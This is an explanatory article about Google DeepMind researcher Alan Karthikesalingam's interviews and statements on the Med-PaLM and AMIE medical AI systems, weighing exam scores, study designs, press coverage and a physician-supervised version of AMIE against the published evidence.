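# Alan Karthikesalingam's interviews and public statements on conversational diagnostic AI

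## His background and the Med-PaLM interviews of 2023

Alan Karthikesalingam is a surgeon by training and a research director at Google DeepMind. He co-led the work on two medical AI systems: Med-PaLM, a 2022 model that answers written medical questions, and AMIE, a later one that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Since 2023 he has spoken about this work in interviews, on podcasts and at company events. He has announced exam scores on stage, but has also warned against reading too much into them.

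He studied neuroscience and medicine at the University of Cambridge, trained as a surgeon in London and took a PhD in vascular surgery. He had published more than 150 papers before he joined Google, according to his Google Research staff profile, *Alan Karthikesalingam*. According to an older version of the profile, also titled *Alan Karthikesalingam*, he joined DeepMind's health research team in 2017 and moved to Google Health in 2019. His early projects there applied AI to eye disease, skin disease, radiology and health records. He is now a Principal Scientist and Director at Google DeepMind and remains an honorary lecturer in vascular surgery at Imperial College London. On the current profile, Google credits him with "the first example of an AI system passing medical license-style examinations". That system was Med-PaLM, and the claim is roughly right, but it needs qualifying as to which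 model took the exam.

### What Med-PaLM was and how Google tested it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model that does this well enough can answer questions. Google's PaLM was an LLM with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Flan-PaLM was a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions.

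Med-PaLM was a fairly light modification of Flan-PaLM. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) explained how they made it in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, a study jointly led by Karthikesalingam and Vivek Natarajan, an AI researcher at Google. Five clinicians wrote model answers to health questions of the kind the public asks. They threw out the questions they could not answer well, which left 40 examples. The team then froze Flan-PaLM's parameters and used the examples to learn one short string of numbers, which goes before every question and acts as an instruction, though people can't read it. The model cannot gain much medical knowledge from 40 examples, but it could learn from them how a careful doctor writes an answer.

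The study's best-known result is Flan-PaLM's score of 67.6% on four-option questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. The previous best was 50.3%, the pass mark is about 60%, and guessing would get 25%. Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% by working through each question 11 times and taking the most common answer. Without this method, it scored 60.3%. On its project page, *Med-PaLM*, Google Research attributes the 67.6% to Med-PaLM. This makes little difference, since the team put Med-PaLM's own score at 67.2% in a later abstract, which the older *Alan Karthikesalingam* profile reproduces.

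The test of written answers is more informative. The team took 140 consumer health questions and collected three answers to each: one from a clinician, one from Flan-PaLM and one from Med-PaLM. Nine other clinicians, from the US, the UK and India, then rated the answers without knowing where they came from. Five laypeople in India judged how helpful they were. The journal version of the study, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, has these results:

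| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| leave out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| carry a potential for harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The first row made the headlines, but the second deserved coverage too. Raters found something wrong or out of place in roughly 26 of Med-PaLM's 140 answers, against two of the clinicians', and the 40 examples had made this slightly worse. Singhal and colleagues suggested that this was because Med-PaLM wrote longer answers, which left less out but had more room for error. They also wrote in their abstract that the model "remains inferior to clinicians".

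Harm figures of 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for doctors, which make the model look safer, are in circulation but need correcting. They come from the introduction to the 2022 preprint, whose results section gives 5.9% and 5.7%. In the journal version, the introduction matches the results. Nature's press office nevertheless sent out the old pair, which Medical Xpress reprinted in *Benchmarking AI's ability to answer medical questions* (2023). With 140 questions, one answer is worth 0.7 percentage points, so Med-PaLM was ahead by one answer in the old pair and behind by less than one in the corrected pair, which is effectively a tie. The measure is also crude, since only one clinician rated each answer and the researchers themselves called the harm ratings subjective estimates.

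### The March talk and an interview about exams

In January 2023, Hsu (2023) reported in *Google's AI is best yet at answering medical and health questions* that Google believed Med-PaLM could not yet perform safely in the real world. On 14 March, Karthikesalingam presented a better model, Med-PaLM 2, on stage at The Check Up, Google's annual health event. PYMNTS confirms the date in *Google Health Looks to Consumerize AI With Chat and Wearables*.

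Karthikesalingam's main news was a score of 85.4% on the licensing questions, as Popular Science's *Google’s AI doctor appears to be getting better* reported. McKay (2023), in *Check Up 2023*, quoted him calling the result "on par with expert test takers". Word & Brown's news story on the event, *Google Flexes Its Health Care AI Muscle* (2023), described the same result as "expert" doctor level and attributed that description to Google. Karthikesalingam's wording was more careful, since the benchmark only measures test performance.

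He added caveats in the talk. Popular Science paraphrased him as saying that clinicians reviewing Med-PaLM's answers found them sometimes less comprehensive than a physician's but generally accurate, then quoted him as saying, "We're still learning." The published ratings of the first model support the point about comprehensiveness (15.3% of answers had important omissions, against 11.1% for physicians). "Generally accurate" fits the consensus rating but is harder to reconcile with the 18.7%, the measure on which the model did worst relative to doctors. Two of his senior colleagues, Yossi Matias and Greg Corrado, were blunter in a company post that day, writing of "significant gaps" when they tested Med-PaLM 2 against 14 criteria.

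Word & Brown also quotes the clearest statement of his general position from that day: "AI on its own cannot solve all of health care's problems." He added, "Medicine, after all, is about caring for people." At the same event, Karen DeSalvo, Google's chief health officer, said that "the future of health is consumer-driven" and predicted that people would expect to start with their phones. Her remarks are compatible with his, but they focus on what patients will want from technology companies rather than on what technology cannot supply.

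At the end of March he gave an interview for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Can Diagnose Medical Conditions at Home. How Good Are They?* "Reality isn't a multiple-choice exam," he said. "It's a nuanced balance of patient, provider and social context." This was a concession, since he had announced an exam score two weeks earlier, and his own study supports it. Singhal and colleagues noted that exam questions are easier than practice because an expert has already gathered the relevant facts into a paragraph, whereas a doctor has to get them from the patient.

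The rest of his argument in that interview is weaker. The magazine paraphrased him as saying that learning what real questions and answers look like lets the AI take in the broader picture of a person's health. The study did not test this. Med-PaLM answered single questions from strangers, without seeing their medical records or being able to ask follow-up questions.

James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, made the same point as Karthikesalingam more forcefully when the Nature paper came out in July. "Practicing medicine does not consist of answering medical questions," he wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study presenting Med-PaLM*, adding that if it did, nobody would need teaching hospitals. Davenport also complained that the researchers had ignored how much of the benchmark the model might have seen in training. This was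 not quite fair, since they did check for overlap and found very little. Anthony Cohn, who works on automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, made the better complaint that outsiders cannot verify the check without details of the training data.

Cohn concluded that LLMs should always be assistants and never the final decision makers. His main reason was that they work statistically and so will probably always produce some false information, but he also cited ethics and legal liability. He added that a human doctor is likely to know when to seek a second opinion, an ability LLMs did not yet have. The study offers slight evidence against that remark. When the researchers let Flan-PaLM withhold answers to the 45% of exam questions on which its repeated attempts agreed least, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. The model therefore had some usable measure of its own uncertainty, at least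 on exam questions, although withholding answers that often would be unacceptable in a doctor.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that chatbots learn from human data and so "have every bias one might imagine". The magazine paraphrased Karthikesalingam as replying that Google's developers and evaluators are a diverse group, which could help them spot problems, and that the work never ends because it depends on how people use the system. His study offers little further support. Raters found biased information in 0.8% of Med-PaLM's answers and 1.4% of clinicians', but they judged bias with a single yes-or-no question, and most of the health questions did not mention a particular patient group. The researchers said this was not a comprehensive assessment of fairness.

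In May he and Natarajan were guests on AI Grand Rounds, the podcast of the medical journal NEJM AI. The episode page, NEJM's *Google's Exploration of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023), summarizes the interview without quoting it. According to the summary, they describe their efforts to adapt and evaluate LLMs for clinical use, and discuss their very different educations and where they think the field is heading.

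### Bloomberg's account and the objections in it

Bloomberg's *Google’s AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023), which appeared on 12 July, the day Nature published the study, describes how the project began. One day in February 2022, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan spent hours discussing how to adapt Google's language models to medicine, and continued over dosas at a restaurant near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. By the end of the evening, Natarajan had drafted a document on the possibilities and difficulties. The team built the model in five weeks over Thanksgiving and Christmas that year, sometimes working 15-hour days. Tao Tu, one of the first researchers on the team, recalled hearing that they planned to have a paper in a month and thinking, "how is that possible?"

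Bloomberg's reporters write that Karthikesalingam started out as a physician and found himself longing for an AI model that could complement his work. They do not quote him in the article, so "complement" is their word, though it is important to everything he has said since.

Karan Singhal, a software engineer on the project, told Bloomberg that Karthikesalingam could easily tell the model's answers from the clinicians' at first and that by the end he no longer could. There is no reason to doubt this, but it is a colleague's recollection of one man's impression, and it concerns how the answers read, not whether they were correct. The nine clinicians in the study did not know who had written each answer, and they still found far more errors in the model's answers than in those written by clinicians.

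Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who is now president of the Signal Foundation, which supports private messaging, raised two worries in the article. One was this gap between sounding right and being right, because convincing but wrong answers can be fatal in medicine. The other was about the buyers, since she described health care as a setting "where the incentives are already calibrated to reduce the amount of care". Rating the model's answers can't settle that second worry. In a LinkedIn post quoted in MobiHealthNews' *Google's medical LLM proves increasing accuracy*, Natarajan hoped instead that Med-PaLM would end up "augmenting our clinicians" and giving them more time with patients. If the software does save doctors' time, the hospital, not Google, will choose whether to use that time for patients or cut staff.

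Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that publication in a journal shows some academic oversight but is not a sufficient standard for using a system in real health care. She said someone would have to examine the system in each hospital that customises it, and that without any requirement for independent testing, everyone has to "rely on the company's words". This seems plainly correct about the Med-PaLM study. Peer reviewers can check whether the write-up is sound, but they do not rerun the test. Nearly all of the study's authors worked for Google or DeepMind, and the same team built the model, designed the rating scheme and wrote up the results.

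Google acknowledged that the model was still far from ready for patient care, and that such models can deliver misinformation convincingly or build in biases that widen existing health disparities. Shek Azizi, a senior research scientist at Google, told Bloomberg that in testing Med-PaLM "may hallucinate and refer back to studies that are not basically there". The company also said that Med-PaLM 2 was not significantly better than the first model at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information, which had been the first model's weakest measure.

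The exam scores quickly went out of date. Med-PaLM 2 finished at 86.5%, and a later review, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 90% on the same benchmark. Singhal, Tu and colleagues published the full Med-PaLM 2 study, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, in a journal only in January 2025, with Karthikesalingam again among the senior authors. According to the abstract on his Google Research profile, Med-PaLM 2 improved on the first model on every measure, and physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

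When West spoke to Bloomberg, before that paper came out, Google had already begun letting a select group of health care and life science organisations test Med-PaLM. Med-PaLM 2 later became one of the models behind MedLM, a family of medical models that, according to Google Research, the company offers to its cloud customers.

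## January 2024: AMIE, the headlines and his call for caution

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to ask questions itself, which Med-PaLM could not do. AMIE takes a clinical history (symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family background) in a text chat and then proposes diagnoses. Karthikesalingam's team posted its study of these conversations on 11 January 2024, before peer review. The next day he and Natarajan published a post about it, and Nature ran a news story that quoted him. Other outlets also covered the result, and at least two made a claim in their headlines that he had told Nature the study did not support.

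### How the examination worked

Medical schools test students with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates rotate through a series of stations, often eight to twelve, and at each one they may meet an actor trained to play a patient from a written case. Examiners score them against a fixed list. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) ran this examination by text chat, with AMIE and human doctors as the candidates.

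The doctors were 20 primary care physicians (PCPs), half in Canada and half in India, with a median of seven years' experience since residency. Twenty patient actors played 149 cases from Canada, India and the UK. Most cases involved the heart, lungs, gut or nervous system. The researchers left out pediatric, psychiatric, intensive care and inpatient cases.

Each actor went through a case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The chats lasted up to 20 minutes, and AMIE and the doctors had instructions never to reveal whether they were human. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each submitted a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The actor scored each conversation on 26 criteria. A relevant specialist then read both transcripts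 and both sets of answers, also unlabelled and in random order, and scored them on 32 criteria. The researchers drew heavily on existing tools for these criteria, including the mark sheets of a Royal College of Physicians examination and the UK General Medical Council's patient questionnaire.

In the preprint, AMIE scored higher on 28 of the 32 specialist criteria and 24 of the 26 actor criteria. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, appeared in Nature in April 2025. It has 159 cases, ten more than the preprint, and AMIE led on 30 of the 32 specialist criteria and 25 of the 26 actor criteria. The added cases were mostly patients who had no new condition, such as one whose constipation had already cleared up. The Nature figures are the better ones to quote, mainly because three specialists scored each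 case instead of one.

The researchers found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors on the two remaining specialist criteria in the Nature version: whether they correctly advised moving the patient to a video or in-person visit, and whether they made things up. Tu and colleagues describe AMIE as "non-inferior" on these criteria, but they report only tests for a difference, and failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the two are equally good. This uncertainty matters most for the second criterion, because AMIE is a language model.

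They scored the diagnoses by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first k on the list. AMIE scored higher than the doctors at every k from one to ten. The doctors listed about five conditions on average while AMIE listed ten, which gave AMIE more chances to include the right one further down but can't explain its lead on the first diagnosis.

The researchers also wanted to know whether AMIE diagnosed more accurately because it asked better questions or because it reasoned better from the answers. They had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' chats. It did about as well as it had from its own chats, and better than the doctors. Tu and colleagues concluded that AMIE was roughly equal to the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because software (Med-PaLM 2, in the preprint)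 graded these lists of diagnoses instead of specialists. In the Nature version, AMIE's lead over the doctors under this grading was significant only when the top four or more diagnoses were counted.

### What he told Nature and what he signed

Karthikesalingam told Nature, "We want the results to be interpreted with caution and humility," according to *Is Google's healthcare AI more human than human physicians?* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article also quotes him as saying that the result "in no way means that a language model is better than doctors" at taking a history. The preprint asks for "humility and caution" too, so this was the team's written position as well as what he told a reporter.

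He also said in the interview that, to the team's knowledge, AMIE was the first conversational AI "designed optimally for diagnostic dialogue", according to a syndicated report in the Mammoth Times. The report paraphrases him as adding that text-only consultations could have put doctors who weren't used to them at a disadvantage.

Becker's Hospital Review also paraphrases him as cautioning that AI may have seemed so considerate because it doesn't get tired. This is a weak caveat. Tiredness probably explains little about a 20-minute chat with an actor, and if it does matter, a tireless machine would have the same advantage in a real clinic, perhaps a bigger one at the end of a long day.

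Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) are more thorough in the post, *AMIE*. The first limitation they give is that the method "likely underestimates the real-world value of human conversations", because the clinicians had to use an unfamiliar chat tool. They call such research "only a first exploratory step on a long journey" and list what they had not yet studied properly, including performance under real-world constraints, fairness, privacy and robustness. They describe AMIE as "early experimental-only work, not a product".

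However, the post's captions are less careful than its text. In the text they write that AMIE performed "at least as well as PCPs" in this setting. They caption one chart with the claim that AMIE "outperformed PCPs on multiple evaluation axes", and another with the claim that it outperformed them on 28 of 32. The captions are accurate, but people who skim a post look at the charts, and a reporter in a hurry could have taken "outperforms doctors" from the captions.

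### What the outlets kept and dropped

Becker's put a rather silly question in its headline, but the article was fair. PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors* at least attributed the claim to Google. Nover (2024) opened a short item for GZERO Media, *Say ‘ahh’ for AI*, by asking whether readers would go to an AI doctor. The headlines that went furthest were Medical Economics' *Experimental AI technology outperforms doctors in taking medical histories, diagnosing conditions* and, from the longevity site lifespan.io, *Google’s Chatbot Does Medical Interviews Better than Humans*.

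| Outlet | Patients were actors | No peer review yet | Doctors not used to text chat | Quotes his warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PYMNTS | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GZERO Media | yes | yes | no | no |
| Medical Economics | yes | no | partly | no |
| *Google’s Chatbot Does Medical Interviews Better than Humans* | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All five outlets mentioned the actors. They covered the caveat about typing, which Karthikesalingam and Natarajan had put first, less well. GZERO left it out, and Becker's mentioned that the consultations were by text without explaining why that mattered. PYMNTS never quoted Karthikesalingam but explained the problem well, describing text chat as a format in which language models excel and doctors may have less experience. It also repeated the call for "appropriate caution" in the preprint. PYMNTS therefore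 informed its readers better about the study's main weakness than Becker's did, even though Becker's ran both of his quotes.

The lifespan.io article is the oddest because its headline contradicts its text, which includes Karthikesalingam's denial and reports that AMIE only matched the doctors in acquiring information. A short qualifier is enough to avoid this problem, as in The Decoder's subheading that AMIE outperforms doctors "in text consultation".

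GZERO's item also wrongly compares AMIE with "a panel of doctors", when each doctor worked alone. Like PYMNTS, it singles out respiratory and cardiovascular illness because the preprint reported AMIE's largest gains there. In the Nature version, AMIE's respiratory lead was significant at every list length, but its lead on the 31 cardiovascular cases was not significant at any. Neither outlet could have known this in January 2024, but it is a good reason not to base a news item on a subgroup of about 30 cases, each scored by one specialist.

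### Three claims that the coverage ran together

Scoring higher in this examination, taking histories better in practice, and being able to replace doctors are three separate claims about AMIE.

The design supports the claim about the examination. AMIE and the doctors faced the same cases in random order, and the result held when Google tripled the number of specialists per case. The weak point is the blinding, because AMIE's replies were longer and more structured than the doctors', and a rater could have guessed which transcript was the machine's. Tu and colleagues also suggest that the replies could have looked as though more time had gone into them. Most of the criteria concerned communication and empathy, so a preference for long, structured replies could have raised many scores at once, and AMIE's lead on 30 of 32 criteria does not amount to 30 independent wins. Such bias is less likely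 to have affected the diagnostic result, because the specialists compared each list of diagnoses with a known answer.

The design does not support the claim about practice. The actors may have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients do. By the count in the Nature version, all but 13 of the 159 cases also involved a new disease. Most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out, and AMIE's lists of ten possible conditions might be a nuisance there. AMIE still seemed to do better on the ten cases added to test this, but ten are too few to tell. In simulations with different kinds of patient, Tu and colleagues also found that AMIE diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English literacy, and a real clinic has to treat those patients too.

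His denial is therefore right about doctors in general. The transcript experiment supports it even within the examination, since AMIE's questions drew out no more useful information than the doctors' did. But "in no way" is a bit strong, because the specialists scored AMIE above the doctors on every criterion taken from the Royal College's history-taking examination. That is some evidence that AMIE takes a good history by text, which is how many people would use such a system.

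Typing did handicap the doctors, but probably not in the way the coverage implied. Doctors mostly text patients about matters such as repeat prescriptions and test results. They are more used to taking histories by voice, where they can hear hesitation, or in person, where they can see a wince. The 20 doctors in the study had two practice sessions, whereas Google had trained AMIE for this kind of chat. All of this may well have lowered the doctors' marks for warmth and explanation.

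It is a poorer explanation of the gap in diagnosis. If typing had kept the doctors from asking the right questions, AMIE should have diagnosed poorly from their transcripts, and it didn't. The doctors had the answers they needed and still produced worse lists of possible diagnoses. Perhaps typing distracted them, or they saw no point in listing unlikely conditions. The transcript experiment also cannot measure what they would have learned from seeing and hearing the patient, which neither transcript recorded. Doctors would probably do better face to face, but the study does not show by how much.

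The examination provides almost no evidence about whether AMIE could replace doctors, because nobody examined a patient or acted on a test result, and nobody got better or worse. Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School who later helped lead Google's study of AMIE with real patients, told Nature that medicine is "so much more than collecting information", as the Mammoth Times reported. But he thought AMIE could be a useful tool.

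### Whether the contest invites the headline

Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that studies of this kind are unfair by design, because text-only comparisons make doctors play on the AI's "home turf". They say these comparisons also feed a public belief that AI can replace doctors, and compare this to declaring that calculators have replaced mathematicians.

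Their argument applies only partly to AMIE. They mainly attack studies in which doctors read a case summary that someone else wrote, while the doctors in the AMIE study had to interview the patient themselves. They also accept text-only comparisons if the researchers openly say that the format handicaps the doctors, and Tu and colleagues come close to saying that in their abstract. They would prefer to give the AI what a doctor can see and hear, but they call this technically infeasible. That judgment was already too pessimistic when they published it in September 2026. A month earlier, Palepu (2026) had announced in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that AMIE could hold live video consultations with simulated patients, although it still cannot examine patients by touch.

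Including doctors also helps show how hard the cases were, without which AMIE's score would mean little. The team could instead have tested doctors working with AMIE, as it had done with an earlier version in a study that Karthikesalingam and Natarajan describe in the same post. Twenty clinicians worked through 303 difficult published cases, and those with AMIE's help produced better lists of possible diagnoses than those with only search engines and standard references. That is much closer to how Karthikesalingam says he wants doctors to use AI, but none of the five outlets in the table mentioned it. This study also compared AMIE alone with unassisted clinicians. AMIE had the right answer in its top ten 59.1% of the time, against 33.6% for the clinicians.

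So the comparison was justified, but the team chose to present the result as a score, "28 of 32", in the abstract. There is decent evidence that such choices matter. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. The odds that a story contained a caveat were nearly ten times as high when the press release had one, and stories were also more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. Press releases with caveats did not get less coverage. The study was correlational and covered health advice and claims about causes, not AI. But a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, also found no significant loss of coverage when researchers suggested adding caveats to press releases.

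The AMIE coverage fits this pattern fairly well. The abstract includes the caveat about text chat, and PYMNTS and Medical Economics both repeated it. Neither the abstract nor the post mentions that AMIE was no better than the doctors at gathering information. That finding was the best support for what Karthikesalingam told Nature, and one sentence about it near the top might have spared him the Medical Economics headline. Google has since used the same format, with patient actors and 21 primary care doctors, to study how AMIE plans treatment, and it also announced that study by comparing AMIE's scores with the doctors' scores.

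## 2025: a long podcast interview and a design for supervision by doctors

On 18 June 2025 Karthikesalingam returned to AI Grand Rounds, the NEJM AI podcast on which he had discussed Med-PaLM two years earlier. He and Anil Palepu, a Google researcher and a lead author of the AMIE study, explained how the team had built and tested AMIE. A month later Karthikesalingam and his colleagues published a design in which AMIE interviews the patient but a doctor decides what to tell the patient about the diagnosis.

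### How AMIE learned to interview

Google had licensed transcripts of 98,919 visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians, which it could use to teach a model to take a history. On the podcast, Karthikesalingam gave two reasons for preferring simulated consultations. Recorded conversations are noisy, and a single illness can present in more ways than a set of recordings is likely to capture.

According to the Nature paper by Tu and colleagues, the transcripts were full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and references to things that neither speaker named. They also covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. So the team trained AMIE on simulated conversations with itself.

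For each condition, a search engine retrieved 60 web passages on who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors manage it. Another model removed the irrelevant passages, and AMIE used the rest to invent a patient with a known diagnosis. Three copies of AMIE then acted out the consultation. One played the patient and answered truthfully, one played the doctor, and one acted as a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, the critic, gave the doctor feedback. The team trained AMIE on the improved conversations and used the new version for the next round. Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

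A model that evaluates its own conversations could easily learn bad habits. The known diagnosis gave some protection, because the team could automatically discard conversations in which the doctor missed it. Empathy and professionalism had no correct answer to check against, so the critic judged them from instructions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE could improve only as far as they managed to describe good dialogue.

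NEJM AI's episode page, *Google’s Efforts to Build Patient-Facing AI* (2025), says the two guests explain that synthetic dialogue "proved more effective than noisy real-world transcripts". The team still kept 89,027 of the recorded conversations in AMIE's training, though the summary makes it sound as though synthetic dialogue replaced them. The training data also included exam questions and summaries of medical notes. Because of this mix, AMIE's scores against doctors can't show by themselves how much the synthetic dialogue contributed.

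His point about the many forms of an illness is sound, but the simulation only partly addressed it. It covered far more illnesses than the recordings did, but each round produced only four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of the rest. Although more rounds would add variety, Tu and colleagues still call for research on varied presentations of the same disease.

Removing the noise may also have a drawback, since a simulated patient who answers truthfully in tidy text is much easier to interview than real patients, who interrupt, use slang and leave things out. AMIE's weaker diagnoses for simulated patients with poor English literacy may be a sign of this. The simulation also required the doctor to reach a diagnosis and a plan every time, which Tu and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for some conditions, especially over chat.

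### Caution from him, a forecast from Palepu

Karthikesalingam said on the podcast that text chat was a practical constraint that limited the findings. This is a little franker than the paper, where Tu and colleagues defend chat as a "representative interface" because people already type to language models and send messages to their doctors.

He also warned that hype can do harm, a reasonable worry after the headlines of January 2024. He pointed out that Google had studied AMIE both as a tool for clinicians and in direct conversation with patients, although the "patients" in the published conversations were actors. In December 2024, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*, had announced a partnership with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, to test AMIE in practice with real patients.

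He wanted clinicians, technologists and patients to lead the field together, and thought that shared methods of evaluation had lagged behind the models. Google's own research supports the second point. For the July paper, the team had to modify an existing scale for clinical notes and write new criteria for supervision, and scores on criteria a team wrote itself are hard to compare with other teams' results.

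Despite this caution, he was optimistic about surgery, the field he trained in. The AMIE studies provide little evidence for or against that optimism, since they test conversation, diagnosis and planning rather than operations.

The episode's forecast came from Palepu, who expected supervised use of such systems within five years, perhaps some of it semi-autonomous. Palepu also said AMIE was research and not a product, as Karthikesalingam and Natarajan had written when they introduced it.

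### What AMIE may say and what the doctor decides

The July paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), shows what supervised use could look like. Karthikesalingam led it jointly with David Stutz, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from the fact that diagnosing and treating individual patients is regulated work, for which a licensed professional has to be accountable.

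Some earlier systems dealt with this by having a doctor follow along. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the chatbot can only talk to as many patients as the available doctors can keep up with. Vedadi and colleagues instead separate the interview from the advice, so that a doctor can review the case later. They call this asynchronous oversight.

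Their version of the system, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, may ask questions, sympathise and summarise what the patient has told it. It may not give "individualized medical advice", which they define as either of two things:

- a diagnosis tailored to the patient, based on an interpretation of their symptoms, history or test results
- a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test or referral

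A separate guardrail model checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply up to three times if it finds advice. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it understood the worry but could not discuss specific possibilities.

g-AMIE still draws up a provisional differential diagnosis after taking a general history, and it asks questions to tell the candidates apart. It then gives the patient a summary to correct and explains that a doctor will see the transcript. Finally, it writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message telling the patient about them.

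The supervising doctor sees the note, the message and the full transcript on one screen, which the team designed with ten outpatient physicians and calls the clinician cockpit. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient learns nothing about the diagnosis until the doctor signs off.

### How the supervised version performed

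The team tested this with 60 written cases. Patient actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a PCP who had at most about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants see patients themselves, in many places under some supervision by a doctor. The human interviewers, 20 PCPs and 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, were all from the US and had to follow the same ban on advice. Twenty PCPs with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and another 19 rated the results.

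| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as graded by software | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably after supervision | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

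g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, 64.2% of them against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. A good clinician wouldn't normally ask about all of them.

In the company's post about the study, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn readers not to conclude that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. The warning is warranted because the team designed the workflow around what an AI does well, and none of the clinicians had trained for it. Medical schools often teach doctors to link their questions to a diagnosis, and doctors in practice tell patients what they think. One PCP in the study told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine to have a blood test because her dose might need adjusting, advice that would have been part of the job in a clinic but broke the study's rules.

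Stutz and Harris also write that raters found no g-AMIE interview that "definitely" contained individualized advice. This is accurate, but the ban on such advice is less exact in practice than its wording suggests. Only 90% of interviews got a clean rating, and the other six fell in a grey area. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one person rated each interview, and three raters who had labelled older AMIE conversations for advice had 80% agreement.

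Raters judged that the supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the human interviewers' diagnoses generally helped. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the difference could partly be regression to the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse than to get better. They also note that the supervisors had no specific training for the task. Several supervisors interviewed afterwards wanted more ways to contact the patient.

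The supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. These errors appeared at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the human groups. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as when g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The supervisors also added advice to seek more urgent care where they thought it was needed. But the raters thought that in 43.3% of cases the supervisor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

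Vedadi and colleagues write in their abstract that g-AMIE's work led to "higher quality composite decisions". This is true when g-AMIE plus a supervisor is compared with a human interviewer plus a supervisor, but the study provides no good evidence that g-AMIE plus a supervisor diagnoses better than g-AMIE alone. A doctor's signature establishes who is responsible, and the doctor may catch a dangerous mistake, but neither necessarily makes diagnosis more accurate.

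The time saving is also uncertain. Supervisors spent about 40% less time on each g-AMIE case than PCPs had spent on a full text consultation in the earlier AMIE study, which involved different doctors. Typing may be slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. Supervisors also took slightly longer over g-AMIE's cases than over those handled by humans, probably because its notes were wordier, and those who were interviewed found the work mentally demanding. In a busy clinic, a tired doctor might start approving messages without reading the transcript. The patient would then lose the protection of supervision, although the doctor would still be accountable.

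### Whether this counts as assisting

People who build medical AI often say that it will assist or augment doctors, and NEJM AI uses "augment" in its summary of the podcast. The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025) defines these terms for describing medical services in American procedure codes. Under its definitions, software is "assistive" if it detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions, and "augmentative" if it analyses data to produce something clinically meaningful that a doctor must still interpret. Software that draws its own conclusions is "autonomous", at one of three levels.

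By these definitions g-AMIE is autonomous. Vedadi and colleagues agree and place their design at level I, the lowest, at which the software offers a diagnosis or plan but a doctor has to act before it takes effect. The American Medical Association revised its categories in May 2026, and its *CPT Appendix S* still requires a doctor at level I to judge whether to implement or reject what the software recommends.

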